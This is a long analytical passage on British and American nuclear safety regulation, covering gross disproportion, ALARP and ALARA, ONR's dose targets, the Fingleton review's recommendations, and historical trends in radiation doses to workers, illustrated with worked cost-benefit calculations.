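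Another objection to cost-benefit analysis, whatever factor is used, is that outsiders may be unable to check it. Scarr (2026), in *Sizewell C*, criticises the platform height planned for a new nuclear power station beside Sizewell B. The platform would stand 7.3 metres above the national reference level for the sea. Scarr quotes a document stating that it would be "grossly disproportionate" to spend a sum on raising it to 8.8 metres, but the sum is blacked out. Without that figure, nobody outside the project can calculate the ratio of cost to benefit or judge whether the cost is grossly disproportionate.

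Scarr also contrasts the planned height with the 14 metres at Hinkley Point C, a station under construction in Somerset. This is weaker evidence, because tides at Hinkley are far higher than on the Suffolk coast. The useful comparison is between Sizewell's flood risk with the lower platform and its risk with the higher one.

European law on medical devices doesn't need a disproportion factor because it leaves cost out. The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 requires manufacturers to reduce risks "as far as possible", which it defines as far as possible "without adversely affecting the benefit-risk ratio". A pacemaker manufacturer therefore couldn't reject a safer battery because it cost twenty times the value of the harm it prevented, but could reject one so bulky that it made the device harder to implant and harmed more patients overall.

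This is stricter than ALARP about money and closer to the older British duty to do whatever is "practicable". It also takes into account the product's benefit to its users, which ALARP mostly leaves out. Cost can still matter indirectly, since a manufacturer that cannot afford a required safeguard may stop selling a device that patients need. The regulation also requires manufacturers to take account of the generally acknowledged state of the art, which gives them some room to argue that a rare and very expensive technique is not yet required.

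### The Nuclear Regulatory Review

The British government, by contrast, has been moving towards giving cost more weight. In February 2025 Keir Starmer, then prime minister, announced a taskforce to review the regulation of civil and military nuclear programmes. John Fingleton, an economist who had run the Office of Fair Trading, led its five members. They reviewed safety, environmental and planning rules, but not nuclear security or fusion. They aimed to make nuclear projects faster and better value without compromising safety, and took the government's commitment to nuclear power as given. In their final report, published in November 2025, they called Britain the most expensive place in the world to build nuclear projects and made 47 recommendations.

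Recommendation 8 would replace gross disproportion with proportionality. Fingleton gives three main reasons: the case law is inconsistent, other countries don't use the concept, and companies should use cost-benefit analysis more often, which makes it important to know what result the law requires. The law firm Burges Salmon, which had made a submission to the taskforce on the issue, presents the recommendation in *A proportionate approach to health safety risk* as a way to give effect to Lord Mance's remark in *Baker*.

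Under the recommendation, new regulations would list what to consider when deciding whether a measure is proportionate. Most of the factors are familiar from ordinary ALARP decisions: the nature of the hazard, its likelihood, the harm it could do and to how many people, and the cost, time and difficulty of the measure. The list also includes official guidance and, finally, whether the measure might wholly or partly prevent "a desirable activity". This wording closely resembles the Compensation Act 2006, which lets courts consider the same thing in negligence claims.

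That last item could change more than removing "gross" would. A company could oppose a safeguard by arguing that it would slow the building of reactors the country wants, an argument ONR has said it lacks the authority to consider. The change could therefore make offsetting easier, because the public benefit of expanding an activity would become a reason to require less protection from each part of it. The government separately plans to let ONR consider national security, climate and economic growth in its decisions.

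Fingleton's examples of waste do not show that the disproportion factor caused it. In one example, the designers of the ABWR reactor added filters to its ventilation during the British approval process, which reduced emissions by the equivalent of one ten-thousandth of the legal dose limit. If this means the public limit of 1 millisievert a year, and cancer risk is proportional to dose, each person's annual risk of a fatal cancer fell by about 5 in a billion. At £2 million per death prevented, that reduction is worth one penny per person per year. Even with a disproportion factor of 10 and 100,000 people receiving the full benefit for sixty years, existing law would have required spending no more than about £600,000, which would not cover an expensive design change.

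The same is true of another dispute over the ABWR, about lifting spent fuel. An inspector cited a rule from Sizewell B, although the two designs were fundamentally different, and suggested alternatives, including a ramp that needed a 230-metre-long structure. Fingleton describes these alternatives as grossly disproportionate and in some cases more dangerous. ONR eventually accepted the original design, after much delay and expense. The company had a good case under existing law, and the problem was how long it took to win.

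Another of Fingleton's cases suggests that companies can sometimes win such arguments sooner. The Atomic Weapons Establishment, which makes Britain's nuclear warheads, saved about £94 million and nine months by persuading its regulators to accept more modest earthquake protection for a new building. But Fingleton found that most ALARP assessments in the industry are qualitative. Companies often estimate the reduction in risk carefully but seldom compare it with the cost, and a lower factor makes little difference to those that never do. Many add a safeguard because they expect that to be easier than arguing with the regulator.

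The UK government accepted all 47 recommendations in principle and set out its plans in *Building our nuclear nation* (March 2026). Its wording on Recommendation 8 is ambiguous. In the main text, the government promises to define gross disproportion in legislation for employers in the nuclear industry, which suggests that the test will survive. In the detailed plan, it promises to clarify the definition of proportionality, "having regard to" Fingleton's suggestions, which leaves room to replace the test. In a statement to Parliament that month, ministers spoke only of clarifying how proportionality should apply (reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, 2026).

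The government also promised that no option it adopts will reduce the protection of workers and the public, which is hard to reconcile with a lower factor. If the factor for a high-risk plant fell from 10 to 1, the law would no longer require measures with a ratio between 1 and 10, including the £30 million storage tanks. Protection might stay the same if companies were not adopting such measures anyway, or if a rule required them to spend the savings on better ones. A definition that kept a factor above 1 for serious risks, and stated it clearly, would fit the promise better.

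Andy Stirling and Phil Johnstone of the University of Sussex doubt the government's assurances more generally. In *UK Civil-Military Nuclear Policy* (Policy Brief, 2026), they argue that the government's nuclear reforms rest on assumption rather than evidence, downplay safety risks and deny that there are trade-offs. The arithmetic of the disproportion factor supports their criticism about trade-offs, at least for this recommendation.

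Ministers planned to consult industry and trade unions by summer 2026 and to finalise the change by the end of the year. Wangmo (2026), in *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul*, reports that the Centre for British Progress, a think tank, found significant progress on only 10 of the wider programme's 47 recommendations by late September, with some clarifications of how to define risk more than 90 days late. By then, the prime minister and chancellor who began the programme had both left those posts (World Nuclear News, *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms*, 2026). In early December 2026 there was still no public sign of regulations changing the gross disproportion test.

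ONR may change the test's practical effect first. It has been revising the principles its inspectors use to assess safety cases, including some of the BSOs. ONR's *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026) gave December 2026 as the expected date for the final version. Moving a BSO would change the factor for plants whose risk is above it, without any new law. In the earlier example, where the factor rises with each tenfold increase in risk, a plant with a risk of 10 units has a factor of 5.5 when the BSO is 1 unit. If ONR raised the BSO to 10 units, the factor would fall to 1 and the owner could refuse the storage tanks.

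## At what level of risk does the duty stop?

The legal duty to reduce risk applies however small the risk becomes. In practice, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) stops pressing nuclear operators for improvements once their risks are about as low as those of everyday life, which it has usually taken to mean a one-in-a-million chance of death per year. The government has been considering whether ONR should go further and presume that an operator at that level has met its duty.

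### From the Sizewell inquiry to one in a million

The framework behind this line came from the Sizewell B inquiry, which also produced the best-known disproportion factors. Sir Frank Layfield, who conducted the inquiry, recommended in his 1987 report that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) publish guidelines on how much risk from a nuclear power station is tolerable. HSE published them in 1988 as *The Tolerability of Risk from Nuclear Power Stations* and revised them in 1992. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), often shortened to R2P2, HSE extended the approach to the other hazards it regulates.

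HSE set numerical boundaries between unacceptable, tolerable and broadly acceptable risks in its document on nuclear power stations, and kept them in R2P2. ONR repeats them in its 2026 draft of the principles its inspectors use. A yearly risk of death is unacceptable above 1 in 1,000 for a worker and above 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public. It is broadly acceptable for both below 1 in a million. The upper limit for workers is meant to exclude risks that would be too high even for deep-sea fishermen and miners.

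### Turning a risk into a dose

Inspectors cannot measure an annual risk of death directly, so ONR translates the boundaries into nine pairs of figures for doses and accidents. In each pair, the Basic Safety Level (BSL) marks the top of the tolerable region and the Basic Safety Objective (BSO) marks the bottom. Two of the BSLs, 20 millisieverts (mSv) of radiation a year for workers and 1 mSv for the public, are also legal limits, while the others are ONR policy.

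The BSO for people living near a nuclear site shows how the translation works. It starts from a broadly acceptable risk of one in a million a year. The next step uses the linear no-threshold model (LNT), which assumes that cancer risk rises in proportion to dose and that no dose is completely safe. Under LNT, each sievert (1,000 mSv) adds 5%, or 0.05, to a person's chance of eventually dying of cancer. Dividing the risk by the risk per sievert gives the dose:

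0.000001 ÷ 0.05 = 0.00002 sieverts = 0.02 mSv a year

The one-in-a-million figure is the amount each year's exposure adds to a person's lifetime risk, because such a cancer would usually appear years later.

The same arithmetic gives the risk that corresponds to other doses to the public.

| Dose to a member of the public | mSv a year | Added risk of fatal cancer from each year |
|---|---|---|
| ONR's existing BSO | 0.02 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
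| Level in ONR's 2026 draft | 0.1 | 1 in 200,000 |
| Recommended maximum for planning a single source | 0.3 | about 1 in 67,000 |
| Legal limit | 1 | 1 in 20,000 |
| UK average from all sources | 2.7 | about 1 in 7,400 |

Not every figure comes from this calculation. HSE's upper boundary for workers, a risk of 1 in 1,000, converts to exactly 20 mSv, the legal limit, although that limit follows international recommendations. But the BSO for employees who work with radiation is 1 mSv, which carries a risk of 1 in 20,000. That is fifty times the broadly acceptable level of 1 in a million, so the BSO must have some other basis.

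For accidents, ONR sets frequencies that fall as the dose rises. In its draft, the lower line is a combined frequency of 1 in 1,000 a year for accidents that would give someone off the site between 1 and 10 mSv. It is 1 in a million for accidents that would give more than 1,000 mSv, and 1 in 10 million for those that would kill 100 people or more. Each upper line is a hundred times higher.

### Below the objective

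An operator that reaches a BSO has satisfied the inspector but may not yet have met its legal duty, since ONR's guide states that the duty to reduce risks is unchanged at that level. An operator may also lawfully stop before reaching the BSO if the cost of the next measure would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit.

Suppose a plant gives each of 10,000 neighbours 0.02 mSv a year, a dose that carries a one-in-a-million risk of death. At £2 million per death prevented, removing that risk is worth £2 per person, so eliminating the dose for everyone is worth £20,000 a year. If a new procedure would halve the dose for £3,000 a year, the operator must adopt it, because the reduction is worth £10,000. This duty applies even though no inspector will ask for the procedure. A filter that eliminates the dose for £1 million a year is not required, since even a disproportion factor of 10 would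 justify spending only £200,000.

At this level of risk, the duty usually requires only cheap measures. It could still matter in a court case, because the court would ask what was reasonably practicable, not whether the risk had reached ONR's objective. This is uncomfortable for an operator, since the regulator cannot confirm that it has complied, even after deciding not to pursue the matter further.

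### The ratchet

In his review of nuclear regulation, John Fingleton argues that the BSOs have become targets in their own right and that regulators have tightened them without good reason. He calls the 0.02 mSv figure overly conservative, noting that it is less than a hundredth of the average dose in Britain. A transatlantic flight gives about 0.08 mSv, as much as four years at the BSO. In Cornwall, where radon gas seeps from the ground, the average is 8.3 mSv a year.

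These comparisons show that the dose is tiny and that nobody could distinguish its effects from other cancers, but not what risk a company may impose on its neighbours. By the arithmetic in the table, the average British dose carries a higher risk than HSE's upper boundary for the public, but nearly all of that dose comes from nature or medical treatment.

Fingleton also says that the British targets are lower than those used abroad. He cites the recommended maximum of 0.3 mSv for a single source and the 0.1 to 0.3 mSv that Canadian and Japanese operators typically adopt. However, those figures are dose constraints, which are maximum doses used in planning, and operators must keep optimising below them. The BSO is the point at which the British regulator stops looking for improvements, so the fact that it is lower than those constraints is no evidence that it is too low.

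His better evidence is that the nuclear regulator lowered its dose targets in 2006 because average doses in the industry had fallen, while acknowledging that its estimates of the risk from radiation had not changed significantly. This creates a ratchet. Companies aim for the target, some beat it, the average falls, and the regulator lowers the target to match. A company that does well raises the standard for everyone, and nobody has to show that the further reduction is worth its cost.

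A figure derived only from one in a million and 5% per sievert cannot ratchet in this way, because neither number depends on how well the industry performs. The criticism applies better to figures like the 1 mSv for radiation workers. The underlying problem is that ONR has used the BSOs both to mark the risk that society broadly accepts and to describe what a modern plant should achieve. Falling doses are good evidence of what plants can achieve, and a reduction duty should take account of them, but they are not evidence of how much risk people accept.

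Defenders of the BSOs reply that they bind nobody and only guide inspectors on when to stop asking questions. Fingleton answers that the regulator's own principles describe them as reflecting modern standards and expectations, and that companies and inspectors treat them as targets and objectives, as their names suggest. Fingleton's argument is stronger. ONR's current guide says that new facilities should aim to achieve the BSOs where reasonably practicable, which goes beyond advice on how inspectors spend their time. And a company that expects questions until its dose falls to 0.02 mSv has good reason to design for that dose, whatever the figure's legal status.

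He argues that the targets make nuclear plants more expensive to design, build, run and dismantle, with no meaningful gain in health. He does not separate the targets' effect on cost from the effects of the other causes he identifies, so the savings from a looser target are hard to estimate.

### ONR's new numbers

Recommendation 7 of the review is that regulators re-examine all their numerical targets and align them with a government definition of tolerable risk and with international levels. ONR's draft, published in July 2026, would rename the BSOs "Regulatory Focus Levels" and the numerical targets "risk indicators". The accompanying consultation document (ONR, 2026) states that the new levels are not targets for duty holders and that inspectors should not seek further improvements once a plant meets them. This is firmer than the current guide, under which inspectors "will not usually"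 do so.

ONR also proposes to raise several of the figures. In normal operation, the level would rise from 0.02 to 0.1 mSv a year for people off the site, and from 0.1 to 0.5 mSv a year for employees who don't work directly with radiation.

ONR bases the off-site figure on the doses that could arise around existing and modern plants, and on how accurately those doses can be measured. It does not claim that radiation is less dangerous than it previously thought. The 2006 change moved the line in the opposite direction, also for practical reasons and not because of new evidence about harm.

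This leaves an inconsistency. Under LNT, 0.1 mSv carries a risk of 1 in 200,000, five times HSE's boundary for a broadly acceptable risk. ONR's draft still treats the Regulatory Focus Level as that boundary, but keeps the level for accidents at a one in a million risk of death for an individual. A neighbour could therefore face a 1 in 200,000 risk from routine emissions that would attract ONR's attention only if it came from accidents.

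ONR could defend the higher figure on other grounds, by comparing it with the risk of crossing the road, which ONR gives as an example of a broadly acceptable risk. Britain has about 400 pedestrian deaths a year, or roughly 6 per million people, which is close to the higher figure of 5 in a million. But the comparison applies equally to the figure for accidents, so it would support raising both figures or neither.

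### Recommendation 6

Fingleton wants ministers to decide what level of nuclear risk is tolerable. That requires judging how society values the benefits and risks of nuclear activity, and he thinks regulators have made that judgment only because the government failed to. Recommendation 6 is that the government should define the tolerability of risk for the nuclear sector, taking account of society's demand for energy, decommissioning and defence.

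It is sensible to consider demand for nuclear power at the upper boundary, where people tolerate a risk in return for a benefit. Demand is much less relevant to the lower boundary. If a risk is broadly acceptable because it is similar to the risks of crossing a road, a greater need for electricity does not make it more acceptable.

In the most important part of the recommendation, ministers would use their powers under the Energy Act 2013 to direct ONR to deem risks below that lower boundary ALARP "unless there are strong and compelling reasons to the contrary". They would give the Environment Agency a similar direction covering ALARA. At present, an operator with a broadly acceptable risk must still be able to show that nothing more is reasonably practicable. Under the direction, the regulator would need a strong reason to say that more was reasonably practicable.

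Fingleton considered a safe harbour, a fixed dose below which the law would treat a risk as ALARP with no exceptions, but decided against it "on balance". He explained briefly that directions would create the right presumptions without one. There are better reasons for the choice. A safe harbour would protect an operator that had refused an improvement costing almost nothing, or whose estimate turned out to be wrong, whereas a presumption lets the regulator respond in both cases. A direction also governs how a regulator carries out its functions and does not change the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, so a court could still find that an operator below that dose had broken the law. Such cases would be rare, though, if the regulator had to start by presuming compliance.

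The UK government asked an independent expert panel to consider whether to direct ONR as the recommendation proposed, but with an exception for "compelling reasons" instead of "strong and compelling" ones. The government also asked for comparisons with nuclear regulators abroad, and with British regulators of other hazardous industries and of medical radiation.

The panel has limited room to change the numbers. The government ruled out revising LNT, the legal dose limits or HSE's framework, including its numerical boundaries. But dividing HSE's boundary of one in a million by a risk of 5% per sievert gives 0.02 mSv, which the government has called overly conservative. The panel could reach a higher figure only by concluding that ONR should stop deriving its targets from HSE's boundaries, and the government did ask it whether that method is appropriate.

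The government wanted the panel's findings by June 2026 so that ONR could use them in its revised principles in December. ONR published its draft figures in July without the findings, and promised to update its risk framework when they arrived. Fingleton had wanted the definition to come before the targets. ONR's consultation closed on 18 September, and Wangmo reported that the definitions were still overdue in late September. ONR has said it is open to revising the principles again after it publishes the final version. Neither the panel's findings nor the final principles appear to have been published by early December 2026.

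### Does a stopping point bring back headroom?

Some people already treat the broadly acceptable level as a threshold. Hazards Forum's *Risk regulation and innovation* describes a threshold below which a risk is "intrinsically ALARP", and proposes that one line of justification should be enough for such risks. Recommendation 6 would produce something close to this, though ONR describes the current law differently.

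A stopping point creates some headroom, but less than an ordinary limit does. Suppose the legal limit is 10 units of risk and the stopping point is 1. A company that halves its risk from 5 to 2.5 gains no headroom, because above 1 it must still justify every control it leaves out. A company that halves its risk from 1.5 to 0.75 gains some. It can then switch off an older control and let its risk rise back to 1, losing a third of the reduction, and the regulator will presume that this is acceptable.

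A company can undo past reductions in this way only up to the stopping point, so where that point is set matters a great deal. The existing BSO for the public is a fiftieth of the legal limit, whereas the level in ONR's draft is a tenth. If a plant now exposes its nearest neighbour to 0.02 mSv a year, its emissions could rise fivefold under the new level before an inspector looked into them. The operator would still have a legal duty to prevent that rise if it reasonably could, but a direction from ministers would make the duty much harder to enforce.

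The extra 0.08 mSv is worth only £8 a year per person by the same valuation as before. A regulator that never stopped asking questions about trivial risks would have less time for serious ones, and companies would have less reason to concentrate their own efforts on serious risks.

A figure for each person's dose also ignores how many people receive it. If 1,000 people each receive 0.1 mSv a year, the expected toll is 0.005 deaths a year, and removing the dose is worth £10,000. If a million people each receive that dose, the toll rises to five deaths a year and the value of removing it to £10 million. A presumption based on individual dose treats the two cases alike. Few nuclear sites would expose so many people to that dose, and the International Commission on Radiological Protection warns against adding up very small doses to predict deaths. But a rule that counted only individual risk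 would work badly for a product with millions of users.

Much also depends on what the regulator would accept as a strong and compelling reason. If it would accept the low cost of a measure that plainly works and costs almost nothing, the presumption keeps most of what the duty now requires at this level. Otherwise, the broadly acceptable level becomes a threshold in practice.

A stopping point is safest where someone can measure the risk. An operator can monitor its emissions, and a regulator can check the readings. But nobody can observe that an accident happens once in a million years, so that figure usually comes from the operator's own model. Under ONR's draft, inspectors withdraw their attention only if the estimate is credible, and they remain free to examine the arguments behind it. Still, if the true frequency is ten times the estimate, an inspector who accepts the estimate will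 stop asking for improvements at a plant that needs them. This mistake is easier to make with an AI model, because there is much less operating experience to test an estimate against.

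## Did radiation doses keep falling under such a duty?

Doses to nuclear workers fell for decades, even though they were already well below the legal limits. Between the late 1970s and the early 2010s, the average dose at the world's power reactors fell from 4.1 to 0.5 mSv a year. In the United States, the total dose per reactor has fallen by about three quarters since 1994, but has hardly changed since 2016. ALARA probably contributed a good deal to the decline, though no comparable group of reactors ran without it. In some other work under the same duty, doses stopped falling much earlier or rose.

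### What the records count

The average individual dose indicates the average worker's risk. The collective dose is the sum of all workers' doses, so 1,000 workers who each receive 1 mSv have a collective dose of 1 person-sievert (person-Sv). Dividing the collective dose by the electricity generated gives the workforce's exposure per unit of electricity.

The average dose can fall while the collective dose stays the same or rises. If ten workers would each receive 10 mSv on a job, replacing them with ten others halfway through cuts the average to 5 mSv. The collective dose is still 0.1 person-Sv, so under the linear no-threshold (LNT) model the expected number of cancers is unchanged.

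*Sources, Effects and Risks of Ionizing Radiation* (2022), a review by the United Nations committee on radiation (UNSCEAR), contains the longest global series of doses. It gives yearly averages for power reactors over five-year periods.

| Period | Monitored workers | Average dose (mSv) | Collective dose (person-Sv) | Per reactor (person-Sv) | Per gigawatt-year of electricity (person-Sv) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
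| 1975–79 | 147,000 | 4.1 | 603 | 3.1 | 10.9 |
| 1985–89 | 431,000 | 2.5 | 1,088 | 2.4 | 5.7 |
| 1995–99 | 448,000 | 1.7 | 777 | 1.9 | 3.1 |
| 2005–09 | 555,000 | 0.7 | 409 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| 2010–14 | 627,000 | 0.5 | 328 | 0.7 | 1.2 |

The average individual dose fell about eightfold. A factor of 1.8 came from spreading the dose across more workers, as the number monitored per reactor rose from about 760 to 1,390. The remaining factor of a little over four came from a fall in the total dose at each reactor.

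The figures from 2000 onwards draw heavily on ISOE, an international database for sharing information on workers' doses and how to reduce them. The Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA) and the International Atomic Energy Agency sponsor it jointly. Its members ran 351 reactors at the end of 2022, according to NEA's *Occupational Exposures at Nuclear Power Plants (2022)* (2025). UNSCEAR's average individual dose rose in the late 1990s before falling again, so the worldwide decline since the early 1990s was not quite as steady as NEA's *Thirty-First Annual Report of the ISOE Programme, 2021* (2025) describes.

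American records go back to 1969 and show a large rise before the decline. *Occupational radiation exposures at light-water-cooled power reactors, 1969–1975*, in the journal *Nuclear Safety*, found that the collective dose per reactor rose in 1975 while the average worker's dose stayed at 8 mSv. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has the longest detailed series for boiling-water reactors, which send radioactive steam through their turbines, exposing workers more than other common designs do. These figures come from the NRC's report for 2001 and its latest report, *Occupational Radiation Exposure at Commercial Nuclear Power Reactors and Other Facilities 2024*.

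| Year | Collective dose per boiling-water reactor (person-Sv) | Workers with a measurable dose, per reactor | Their average dose (mSv) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1973 | 3.8 | 445 | 8.5 |
| 1980 | 11.3 | 1,316 | 8.6 |
| 1984 | 10.0 | 1,530 | 6.6 |
| 1994 | 3.3 | 1,059 | 3.1 |
| 2004 | 1.6 | 970 | 1.6 |
| 2024 | 0.95 | 857 | 1.1 |

Between 1973 and 1984 the average worker's dose fell by more than a fifth, while the total dose at each reactor rose more than two and a half times. Judged by individual doses alone, protection would have seemed to be improving. The method of calculating total dose changed in 1994, so comparisons across that year are approximate.

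Across all American power reactors, the collective dose per reactor fell from 2.03 person-Sv in 1994 to 0.53 in 2024, and the collective dose per gigawatt-year fell from 2.9 to 0.6. The average dose among workers with a measurable dose fell from 3.0 to 1.4 mSv. These averages count each person once, although many contractors work at more than one plant. Counting contractors separately at each plant would lower the 2024 average to 0.9 mSv.

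The American legal limit is 50 mSv a year. The average exposed worker received about 6% of that in 1994 and now receives less than 3%. The number of reactor workers who received more than 20 mSv in a year fell from 548 in 1994 to 17 in 2024. At the US Department of Energy's sites, the average measurable dose in 2024 was 1% of the limit, according to ORISE's *2024 Summary*.

Britain's record is harder to interpret. UNSCEAR's figures for gas-cooled reactors fell from 2.8 to 0.06 mSv per worker. Nearly all of these reactors were British, and since 1998 all of them have been, but the figures exclude Britain's one pressurised-water reactor, Sizewell B.

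### How plants cut doses

Workers receive most of their dose from gamma rays while a reactor is shut down for refuelling and maintenance. A worker's dose is the radiation level multiplied by the time spent in it, so a plant can reduce the radiation, the time or the number of people exposed.

Suppose ten workers need five hours each to replace a valve where the radiation level is 0.2 mSv an hour. The job's collective dose is 10 × 5 × 0.2, or 10 person-mSv. Flushing radioactive deposits out of the pipe halves the level, and hanging lead blankets around it halves it again, to 0.05 mSv an hour. If rehearsing on a full-size model also cuts the work to three hours each, the collective dose falls to 1.5 person-mSv. Whoever hangs the blankets might receive another 0.1 mSv.

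At £2 million per death prevented and a 5% risk of fatal cancer per sievert, avoiding one person-mSv is worth £100. These savings are therefore worth only about £840 in total, or £2,500 with a disproportion factor of 3. As a result, ALARA favours measures that are cheap, can be reused on many jobs, or also save time.

Before a shutdown, managers estimate the dose for each job and combine the estimates into a dose budget. Workers wear electronic dosimeters that display their dose as it builds up. If a job is running over budget, supervisors can stop it to find out why. Cameras and robotic arms do some inspections that people once did by hand.

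Operators reduce radiation at its source by adjusting the chemistry of the cooling water to slow corrosion and by replacing parts that contain a lot of cobalt. The water corrodes metal parts and carries the particles through the reactor core, where some become radioactive cobalt-60 and later settle inside the pipes. Both measures reduce workers' exposure on every later job, unlike lead blankets, which shield only the places where they are hung.

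Plants also copy one another, using ISOE to exchange comparisons of techniques and cost-benefit analyses (NEA, 2024). The NRC ranks American plants by their collective dose over three years and uses the rankings to help decide how many hours of inspection each one gets, so a plant with high doses can expect more.

### What caused the decline?

Lower legal limits explain little of the fall in radiation doses at American nuclear plants. The NRC last made major changes to its radiation standards in 1991, and plants had to comply by January 1994. The annual limit has been 50 mSv since then, but the collective dose per reactor fell by 74% over the next thirty years.

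The faster decline in doses also came before ALARA was a legal duty, so the duty cannot have caused it. Before the 1991 revision, American rules said that plants *should* keep doses as low as reasonably achievable, and afterwards they required it. At boiling-water reactors, the dose per reactor fell by 71% between 1980 and 1993, and by another 71% between 1993 and 2024. Inspectors could still press plants to follow ALARA while it was only advice.

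The starting point in 1980 was unusually high. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, plants had to make many safety modifications, and installing them exposed workers to radiation. The NRC attributes the decline since 1994 partly to the completion of this work, and also to plants' continuing efforts to reduce exposure and their sharing of techniques. But dose per boiling-water reactor had already doubled between 1973 and 1977, so the accident was not the only cause of the rise.

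Shorter shutdowns clearly help to lower doses. The Shearon Harris plant in North Carolina had a collective dose of 0.003 person-Sv in 2023, when it had no shutdown, and 0.2 person-Sv in 2024, when it refuelled. Companies also have a strong commercial reason to keep shutdowns short. A 1,000-megawatt reactor that sells power at $50 a megawatt-hour loses $1.2 million of sales for each day it is shut.

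However, shutdowns cannot explain the whole decline. American reactors produced 79% of their maximum output in 1994 and 91% in 2001, which suggests that they spent much less time shut down. Since then, output has mostly stayed between 90% and 95% of the maximum, but the dose per reactor has halved, from 1.07 to 0.53 person-Sv. In 2024, days of shutdown at pressurised-water reactors rose by 25%, but their collective dose rose by only 1%.

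Reactor design and plant closures explain much of the fall in the British average. UNSCEAR found that workers at the earliest gas-cooled reactors, which had steel pressure vessels, averaged about 8 mSv a year, compared with less than 0.2 mSv at later ones, whose concrete vessels gave better shielding. If a third of the workforce were at old reactors and received 8 mSv, and the rest received 0.2 mSv, the average would be 2.8 mSv, the same as the British starting figure. Closing the old reactors would cut it to 0.2 mSv without any improvement at the others. However, doses at the older reactors fell considerably in the early 1990s, and the final average of 0.06 mSv suggests that the newer ones improved too.

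Closures matter less in the United States, where the number of operating reactors stayed at 104 from 1999 to 2012, with the same mix of types, while the dose per reactor fell by 41%. *Errata for 1991 LWR Occupational Dose Data Report* (Hinson, 1992), an NRC staff memorandum, notes that 111 reactors had a lower total dose in 1991 than 57 had in 1977. Newer reactors may have contributed to that earlier fall, but replacing components in old reactors, the kind of improvement ALARA calls for, also reduces doses.

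Spreading the dose over more people does not explain the American decline after 1994 either. The number of reactor workers with a measurable dose fell by half, from about 71,000 to 36,000, so the average would have doubled if the total dose had stayed the same.

The effect of industry targets is harder to separate from the effect of ALARA. American nuclear companies have long compared their collective doses through the industry's own safety organisation, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, and a manager may care more about a poor ranking than about a general duty. But managers judging what is reasonably achievable will naturally look at what similar plants have achieved, so the rankings are partly a way of applying ALARA. Britain's lower dose targets of 2006 can't have caused the earlier fall in doses, because the regulator lowered the targets in response to it.

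ALARA therefore seems to have worked alongside commercial pressure and comparison between plants. It helps explain why companies kept looking for ways to cut doses far below the limit, but the record doesn't show what share of the decline it caused.

### Where doses stopped falling

At heavy-water reactors, which are most common in Canada and India, the collective dose per reactor barely fell between 1990–94 and 2010–14, from 1.1 to 1.0 person-Sv. The collective dose per gigawatt-year rose from 2.4 to 3.1 person-Sv between the late 1990s and the early 2010s. These reactors produce a lot of tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen that workers can take into their bodies, and it contributes around a fifth of their dose. Average individual doses continued to fall, but partly because more workers shared the total.

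In medicine, the worldwide average dose fell from about 0.8 mSv in the late 1970s to 0.5 mSv in the late 1980s, then levelled off. In industry outside nuclear power, it fell from 1.6 to 0.4 mSv by the late 1990s and then also levelled off. UNSCEAR warns that both estimates are uncertain, especially for medicine, where better counting accounts for some of the growth in the recorded workforce.

The clearest rise was among American industrial radiographers, who use radioactive sources to look for flaws in welds and other metalwork. Their average measurable dose increased from 4.4 mSv in 1992 to 6.7 mSv in 2001. In 2001, those who travelled between sites averaged 6.8 mSv, compared with 0.7 mSv for those who worked at a single site. The NRC explains that someone working on an oil platform may have little shielding and no room to stand further from the source. The number of firms in the data halved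 over the period, so the mix of work may also have changed. Still, reactor workers' doses fell under the same regulator and the same duty.

Some apparent increases come from changes in measurement. The average recorded dose in nuclear fuel factories rose from 1.0 to 1.4 mSv in the late 1990s, after the United States began to include radiation from uranium dust that workers were already inhaling.

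At American power reactors, the collective dose per reactor was 0.54 person-Sv in 2016 and 0.53 in 2024, with no clear trend in between. The average measurable dose rose from 1.2 to 1.4 mSv over the same period because the total dose fell slightly while the number of workers with measurable doses fell by a larger proportion. In 2023, the collective dose at boiling-water reactors was 12% above the average of the previous five years, but it fell sharply in 2024.

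A plateau doesn't necessarily mean that plants have stopped meeting the duty. At the British values used above, eliminating the remaining 0.53 person-Sv per reactor would be worth £53,000 a year. With a disproportion factor of 3, a measure that removed a tenth of that dose would be required only if it cost less than about £16,000 a year. Plants may have used up the cheap improvements, or they may have become less ambitious, and the dose figures alone can't show which.

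### Did growth offset the reductions?

Growth in nuclear power offset about half of the worldwide reduction in collective dose that lower doses per unit of electricity would have brought. In the late 1970s, reactors generated 55 gigawatt-years of electricity a year, at 10.9 person-Sv per gigawatt-year. The dose per gigawatt-year later fell to 1.2 person-Sv, which would have cut the annual collective dose from about 600 to 66 person-Sv if output had stayed the same. But output grew fivefold, so the collective dose fell only to 328 person-Sv.

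The collective dose rose by 80% between the late 1970s and the late 1980s, as output more than tripled while the dose per gigawatt-year nearly halved. UNSCEAR attributed part of the increase to work after the Chernobyl accident. Neither the individual dose limits nor ALARA prevented the rest, since each operator could keep doses at its own plant reasonably low while the industry built more plants.

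This was not offsetting, because companies built reactors to sell electricity and there is no sign that worker doses had been limiting construction. For the same reason, the record is a poor test of how companies would act under a threshold that restricted their growth. American plants after 1994 used up very little of their improvement through growth, as their output rose by 19% while their collective dose fell by 77%. However, they too were far below the limit.

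The spreading of dose across more workers between 1973 and 1984 is closer to offsetting. A limit on each person's dose lets a plant operator do more radioactive work by hiring more people, so the total dose can grow while every worker stays within the limit. A duty that covers collective dose discourages this because the operator also has to consider the total.

Dose records also cannot show whether a plant reduced its workers' exposure by taking more risk elsewhere. Hinson listed inspections among the jobs that contributed most to high doses in 1991. According to UNSCEAR, the dose from inspection jobs at pressurised-water reactors fell by 35% per reactor between the early 2000s and the early 2010s. Better tools could explain the fall, but so could fewer inspections, which would make a plant more likely to miss a dangerous crack.

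## Why is the United States replacing the duty with fixed dose levels?

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) wants to drop ALARA because it believes that companies and inspectors have come to pursue every possible dose reduction, when the duty requires only reasonable ones. The NRC has not concluded that low doses are harmless, and the rule it proposed in July 2026 would keep the general dose limits and the scientific model behind ALARA. Below those limits, the rule would replace the duty with fixed dose levels at which a company must take particular precautions. This goes further than the parallel British reform, which would leave the reduction duty in the statute.

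### Executive Order 14300

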